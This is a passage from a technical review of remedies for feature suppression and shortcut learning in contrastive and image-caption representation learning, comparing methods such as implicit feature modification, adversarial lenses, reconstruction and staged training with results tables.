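ACL was better at classifying images that an attacker had altered slightly, and IFM was better on unaltered ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since ACL trains the encoder on altered pixels and IFM leaves pixels unchanged. For the same reason, Robinson and colleagues say that IFM is not suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts, and they suggest combining it with methods that work on pixels. The colour fringes that Doersch and colleagues found in patch tasks would be an example of such a shortcut.

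Like IFM, AdCo is an adversarial method that works on embeddings. It replaces the stored negatives of momentum contrast with about a million trainable numbers, which it adjusts to raise the loss while the encoder is trained to lower it. AdCo uses the same negatives for every anchor, so it makes the task harder on average, whereas IFM shifts the negatives separately for each anchor. AdCo also increases computation by about 7%.

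AdCo reached 78.9% on the 100 ImageNet classes, below both MoCo-v2 and IFM. However, Robinson and colleagues took most of its settings from their tuned version of MoCo-v2 and tuned only two settings specific to AdCo. When both methods used the settings recommended for the full ImageNet, AdCo scored 72.4% and MoCo-v2 71.8%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which adversary is better.

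### Later criticism and tests

Several later papers on feature suppression cite IFM but take a different approach. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) adopts Robinson and colleagues' two propositions and proposes a loss based on unbalanced optimal transport, which matches two distributions without requiring a complete match. Wu and colleagues list IFM among existing remedies but use SimCLR as their main contrastive baseline. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* is more sceptical of the general approach of trying to remove suppression while keeping the dataset fixed, and argues that the structure of the dataset itself deserves attention.

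Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) object in *Learning the Unlearned* that adversarial training doesn't ensure that an encoder keeps the features it has already learned well. They make the same criticism of the learned views in *Feature Dropout*. They are right that the combined objective doesn't guarantee this, but Robinson and colleagues included the ordinary loss to preserve those features, and no feature got worse in their Trifeature experiments.

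In the same paper, Trifeature results depend heavily on the baseline. Without IFM, a linear readout of shape reached 44% with SimCLR and 85% with MoCo-v2. Texture rose from 92% to 99%, and colour stayed at 100%. Changing the contrastive method can thus greatly improve one feature without harming the others, so IFM is not the only way to improve features simultaneously.

Rho and colleagues tested a margin's effect on the gradient separately from its other effects. They multiplied the gradients for each anchor by 1/(1 − αp), the factor for IFM's perturbed loss when α equals 1 − e^(−2ε/τ). They tried α = 0.25 and α = 1 with SimCLR and a recent version of momentum contrast on four datasets. Across these sixteen comparisons, accuracy changed by −0.3 to +0.7 points, and they concluded that the effect brought no significant improvement. This casts some doubt on IFM's gains in object recognition,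 but it doesn't contradict the Trifeature result, which comes from measuring each feature separately.

The most demanding test uses pairs of images and captions. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) gave every image a unique number, printed it on the image as handwritten digits and added it to the end of each caption. They did this after augmentation so that augmentation could not remove the numbers. The image and text encoders could then match every pair using the numbers alone.

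They fine-tuned CLIP, which had already learned from a very large collection of images and captions, and trained VSE++, a smaller model, from scratch. They then removed the numbers and tested how well each model could find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score is the sum of six percentages, so the maximum is 600. The table gives averages over three runs, with IFM's budget chosen on separate validation data.

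| Model and dataset | No numbers, ordinary loss | No numbers, IFM | Numbers in training, ordinary loss | Numbers in training, IFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 544.9 | 436.7 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 446.9 | 449.5 | 159.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.3 | 400.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.4 | 359.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

When Bleeker and colleagues put the numbers only on the images or only in the captions, where they couldn't help with matching, scores barely fell, so the numbers did not simply obscure the pictures or captions. With numbers in both, VSE++ learned to match images and captions using only the numbers.

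For CLIP, IFM recovered about 55% of the lost score on Flickr30k and about 26% on MS-COCO. For VSE++, it recovered nothing, and it lowered the score slightly on data without the added numbers. This difference fits the algebra fairly well. A unique number separates every pair from every negative, so an encoder that uses only the number can make both the ordinary and the perturbed loss very small. IFM therefore does little to make a model trained from scratch learn from the picture. CLIP already had useful features before fine-tuning, and IFM may have made it lose them more slowly. Bleeker and colleagues did not test that explanation, for example by tracking the features during fine-tuning.

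They did show that the shortcut can be overcome. When they also trained the caption encoder to reproduce a separate language model's description of the caption's meaning, VSE++ scored 274.6 on Flickr30k and 71.3 on MS-COCO. The encoder could no longer rely on the shortcut number alone, because that number contains no information about the caption's meaning.

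## What else has been tried against shortcuts that augmentation cannot remove?

When Bleeker and colleagues printed the same unique number on each image and its caption, a model trained from scratch learned only the numbers. Implicit feature modification, which makes the matching task harder, did little to change this while the model could still solve the task using the numbers alone. Other methods hide the easy cue before the encoder receives the image, give the encoder a task that the cue can't help with, or compare only images that share the cue.

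### A network that hides easy cues

In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) train a second network, called a lens, to alter images in ways that make the encoder's training task harder. They assume that if the encoder finds a cue quickly, the lens can quickly learn to spoil it.

The lens L turns each image x into an altered image L(x) of the same size. The encoder attempts the task on the altered image, and usually on the original too, and training lowers its loss as usual. The lens trains at the same time to raise that loss without changing the image much:

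$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - L(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

λ controls how heavily the lens is penalized for changing pixels. In a task where the encoder had to identify a photograph's orientation, a lens with a high λ altered mainly a dog's eyes and nose, while one with a lower λ also altered its legs. The viewmaker networks in *Feature Dropout* later used a similar setup, in which two networks are trained against each other.

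Eyes and noses also help in recognising dogs, and nobody can know in advance which features a later task will need. Minderer and colleagues therefore run the trained encoder on both the original and altered images and join the two outputs into one representation.

They first tested the lens by adding either a small arrow or a shift between the colour channels to CIFAR-10 images, so that the encoder could detect an image's orientation without using its content. Linear evaluation accuracy on the ten classes fell from 81.8% to 17.8% with the arrow and 19.3% with the colour shift. With the lens, accuracy was 76.8% and 73.5%.

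They then trained on ImageNet with four tasks: rotation, finding the relative position of two patches, solving jigsaw puzzles, and Exemplar. In Exemplar, the closest of the four to contrastive learning, the encoder brings eight altered copies of an image together and pushes other images away. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and on Places205, a set of scene photographs.

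| Task | ImageNet, no lens | ImageNet, lens | Places205, no lens | Places205, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6 | 48.6 | 39.2 | 40.6 |
| Exemplar | 43.7 | 46.1 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Patch position | 40.2 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Jigsaw | 37.2 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 40.9 |

The lens helped every time, though by far less than with the planted cues. Some of the gain may come from joining two outputs, which gives the classifier more information. Minderer and colleagues duplicated the features of the encoders without a lens to equalise the size, but a copy contains no new information. Their comparison using the altered images alone is a better check, and it still showed gains of 1.1 to 3.6 points on ImageNet.

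The lens's main weakness is its penalty on pixel changes. The penalty is small for hiding a logo or a faint colour fringe, but large for removing an overall tint, which means changing every pixel. The random bits in Chen, Luo and Li's RandBit images fill whole channels, so hiding them would also incur a large penalty. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) also describes the lens as restricted to self-supervised learning, and proposes a related design for classifiers.

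### Reconstruction as an added task

Sometimes people want to recognise both features, such as a printed digit and the photograph behind it, so neither should be hidden. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) adds a task that needs both. Its method, predictive contrastive learning, blanks out random patches of an image and trains a decoder to restore the whole image from the encoder's output. As with the variational autoencoder trained on random bits, the reconstruction error stays high if the encoder's output leaves out the digit.

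Training starts with this task alone, then adds the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\lVert D(E(M(x))) - x\rVert_2$$

M(x) is the image with patches missing, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and λ is 10. Users discard the decoder after training, so the encoder takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why contrastive training alone might get stuck. If the best possible embeddings with too few dimensions to hold every feature are lengthened with zeros, their dot products don't change, so the loss doesn't either. The gradient in the new dimensions is zero because it is a weighted sum of embeddings that are all zero there. Training can therefore stall while many of the encoder's dimensions are unused. Escaping would also lower the loss only slightly, since the lowest possible loss barely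 improves beyond about 200 dimensions.

This doesn't prove that real training stalls there, because the point may be a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions. Small random disturbances usually carry gradient descent away from such points. But the result fits one experiment, in which increasing SimCLR's features from 512 to 1,024 dimensions left digit accuracy at about 16%.

The table shows the linear-evaluation accuracy (in per cent) of momentum contrast (MoCo) with and without the added task, alongside the accuracy of a network trained on all the labels. The first two rows use digits printed over photographs of objects. The others use FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces.

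| Feature | MoCo | With reconstruction | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 15.7 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| Background object | 48.5 | 46.5 | 54.5 |
| Age | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.8 |
| Gender | 78.6 | 87.2 | 91.9 |
| Ethnicity | 61.9 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

Robinson and colleagues object that combining contrastive learning with an autoencoder was found to harm some features in order to save others. The table shows a milder version of this pattern. Background and ethnicity, the features that MoCo already represented best relative to supervised training, each lost a little, though far less than the 73 points gained on digits. MoCo would still have been slightly better for someone who needed only the background.

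The benefit of adding reconstruction nearly disappeared when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder on labels. MoCo then reached 92.7% on digits without reconstruction and 93.3% with it. Reconstruction therefore matters most to people who keep the encoder frozen or have few labels.

Reconstruction favors large objects, because pixel errors count in proportion to area. The smallest digits in Chen, Luo and Li's MultiDigits images cover about 3% of the canvas, so leaving one out would add little to the loss. The encoder may also keep detail that no later task needs, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues add in *Learning the Unlearned* that reconstruction takes too much computation for models as large as CLIP.

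### Training in stages

Robinson and colleagues' second proposition says that an encoder suppresses any feature that all its negatives share with the positive pair. Zhang and colleagues use this deliberately, but keep an earlier encoder that has already learned the feature. Their method, multistage contrastive learning, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary contrastive encoder.
2. Divide its representations into K clusters of nearby points. If the encoder learned mainly colour, the images in each cluster have similar colours.
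3. Train a new encoder, drawing the negatives for each image only from that image's own cluster. Colour hardly separates these images, so the new encoder has to use something else, such as texture.
4. Cluster the new representations as well. In the next stage, the negatives must share both cluster labels with the image, so neither colour nor texture helps much.

Finally, the method joins the outputs of all the encoders into one representation. No encoder has to preserve what the previous ones learned, which seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues started each stage from the previous encoder's weights, shape accuracy on Trifeature ended at 42%, versus 75% when each stage started from scratch at the same temperature.

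The table compares three stages with SimCLR and two other remedies by linear evaluation accuracy, in per cent. The CIFAR-MNIST dataset adds a handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth channel, and CelebA contains celebrity faces.

| Feature | SimCLR | Implicit feature modification | *Feature Dropout* | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (Trifeature) | 81 | 99 | 75 | 100 |
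| Object (CIFAR-MNIST) | 29 | 11 | 78 | 87 |
| Digit (CIFAR-MNIST) | 98 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 75 | 70 | 89 | 79 |

Staged training was the only method that matched or improved on SimCLR on every feature tested. But its three stages took 600 epochs and produced a representation three times as large, while the two other remedies each used one encoder and 200 epochs. A fairer baseline would combine three SimCLR encoders trained from different random weights.

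That baseline could hardly explain the result for photographed objects, because at two of the three temperatures tested, SimCLR was at chance (10%) on them and staged training reached 87%. It might explain more of the gain on ImageNet, where a smaller network rose from 45.6% after one stage to 48.2% after three, since Zini and colleagues gained 3 points on vegetables and fruit just by joining two encoders trained with the same augmentations.

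It is also hard to know how many stages a dataset needs. With only two clusters per stage, the digits in CIFAR-MNIST continued to suppress the objects through stage 4, and then the encoder switched abruptly to the objects at stage 5. More clusters speed this up, but each combined group needs enough images to fill a batch. If the dataset has M images and the batch size is b, N rounds of clustering must satisfy

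$$K^N \le \frac{M}{b}$$

This limit suggests that staged training would fail against a number unique to each image. Clustering might group images with similar numbers, but no two images would have the same number, so it would still identify the right partner in every batch. The digits that differed within a group would be as easy to read as before. Handwritten digits are a more favourable case, because the handwriting within a cluster becomes hard to tell apart.

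Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, whose image encoder learns by matching images with captions. They fine-tuned it in three further stages on Conceptual 12M, a large collection of captioned images. Each stage started from CLIP's original weights and changed only the last six blocks of the image encoder. They then joined the outputs of the original encoder and the three fine-tuned ones.

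The test was MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP represents as nearly identical despite visible differences. For example, the model has to match two pictures of a rabbit with "a rabbit facing left" and "a rabbit facing right". Average accuracy over nine attributes rose from 20.0% to 32.6% for a large CLIP model and from 19.3% to 24.4% for a smaller one.

The benchmark is small. Scores for each attribute move in steps of 6.7 points, which implies 15 questions per attribute and 135 in all, so the large model went from 27 correct answers to 44. Its accuracy on colour and appearance doubled from 40% to 80%, but its correct answers on orientation and direction, the attribute in the rabbit example, fell from four to one. Joining the outputs evidently doesn't guarantee that a later comparison can still use the information from each encoder.

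The original CLIP also had no extra training on these captions, so ordinary fine-tuning might have produced part of the gain. The four joined encoders need 75% more compute to run than one. Averaging their weights into a single model removed this extra compute and still scored 29.6%.

### Captions as the second view

Models like CLIP pair an image with a caption instead of a second view. Augmenting the image leaves the caption unchanged, so hiding anything the caption describes makes the caption wrong. For instance, "a red car" no longer matches the image if augmentation removes the car's colour.

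Bleeker and colleagues, whose planted numbers stay in both the image and the caption, also varied how much the numbers revealed about which images and captions belonged together. When every pair carried the same number, CLIP's scores didn't change. As the range of numbers grew, the models became worse at matching images and captions without them. After training with a unique number for each pair, both models matched the test pairs perfectly if the numbers were present. Without them, CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning, so training had removed or hidden features it already had.

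Latent target decoding is a remedy that resembles reconstruction. It trains the caption encoder to reproduce the single vector that the language model Sentence-BERT uses to represent the caption, rather than to rebuild the caption word by word.

Latent target decoding was the only remedy that helped VSE++, the model trained from scratch, as the scores in the previous section show. For CLIP trained with numbers, it raised the matching score from 436 to 464 out of 600 on Flickr30k, and from 149 to 223 on MS-COCO. Implicit feature modification did better with CLIP on both datasets. Neither remedy came close to restoring the scores from training without numbers.

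Bleeker and colleagues also argue that ordinary captions cause a related problem. One caption of a photograph might mention boats and a red car, and another boats and a car on a street. According to their theorem, contrastive training keeps only what the image shares with the caption it is matched to, so the representation never holds everything mentioned across the captions. But as they acknowledge, the InfoNCE loss has no term that penalises extra information. Training also pairs the image with each caption in turn, so encoding "red" and encoding "street" can each lower the loss at some point. The planted numbers are much better evidence of suppression than the theorem.

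*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) identifies a shortcut in real captions. Long captions usually open with a one-sentence summary and then add detail. The summary is often enough to find the right image, so the model learns mainly from the opening and matches the rest of the caption poorly. The proposed remedy, DeBias-CLIP, drops the summary during training, samples from the remaining sentences, and adds padding so that training reaches every position in the text. It improved retrieval with both long and short captions and made the model less sensitive to sentence order.

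Augmentation can also alter the caption. Deleting sentences from the caption may remove a cue that image augmentation can't, provided that someone has found the cue and the remaining sentences still describe the image.

*SuperCLIP* (2025) adds a linear layer to the image encoder and trains it to predict the words of the caption, without anyone having to find the shortcut cue. Words that aren't needed to find the right caption, such as those describing a small object, still contribute to this added loss. The aim is close to that of latent target decoding, but the added task acts on the image encoder.

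Shortcuts can also appear late in training, according to *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026). Suppose four reports in a batch all correctly describe a given scan, but only one is paired with it in the dataset. An encoder that uses only medical meaning must give all four the same score, so the paired report's probability is at most 1/4. With m such reports, this encoder's loss can't fall below log m, which is 1.39 for four reports.

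At that floor, the encoder can lower the loss further only by using something that singles out the recorded report, such as a habit of wording that happens to go with one scan. If a cue raises only the partner's score (its similarity divided by the temperature), the loss falls at a rate of

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

per unit, or 0.75 for four reports. Classification can therefore get worse while the training loss continues to fall. In RandBit, the easy cue kept the encoder from learning the content. Here the encoder has learned the content first, and the loss then rewards the cue. If the target instead divides the probability equally among the four reports, this reward is zero, but that requires knowing which reports fit which scans.

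### Comparisons with strong augmentation

Minderer and colleagues compared the lens with hand-designed augmentations. Exemplar and the patch tasks normally convert some images to grey. The lens made up for omitting this step, and Exemplar did better with the lens alone than with both. In the patch-position task, the lens also partly replaced random shifts of the patches. It couldn't replace standardising each patch's colours, probably because shifting a whole patch's colours incurs a large pixel penalty.

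With SimCLR's full augmentations, the lens lowered ImageNet linear evaluation accuracy below the 68.9% baseline at every λ tested. The lens mostly faded colours and blurred fine detail, much as SimCLR's own augmentations do. When Minderer and colleagues removed colour jitter and blur, the lens improved accuracy, but not beyond that of standard SimCLR.

On other tasks, the lens did improve on strong augmentation alone. It raised SimCLR's average score from 48.8 to 51.5 after fine-tuning on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks. Most of the gain came from the benchmark's "structured" tasks, where the score rose from 33.8 to 40.2, while the score on natural photographs fell by about a point. On images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 29% to over 40%.

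Li and colleagues removed augmentations one by one with and without reconstruction. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

| Augmentations | MoCo | MoCo with reconstruction | Reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 71.1 | 71.0 | 43.7 |
| Without colour distortion | 60.4 | 65.9 | 43.5 |
| Cropping only | 59.0 | 64.1 | 42.7 |

Reconstruction recovered about half of what MoCo lost without colour distortion, but it added nothing when MoCo used the full set of augmentations. Colour distortion was therefore the better remedy for recognising objects in ImageNet photographs, and it is much simpler. Reconstruction is more useful for images like the digits over photographs, where any augmentation that removed the dominant feature would also remove information people want.

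Zhang and colleagues compared staged training with other remedies but did not vary the strength of augmentation. Bleeker and colleagues could not test the effect of augmentation strength, because in their design augmentation never changes the numbers used as shortcuts.
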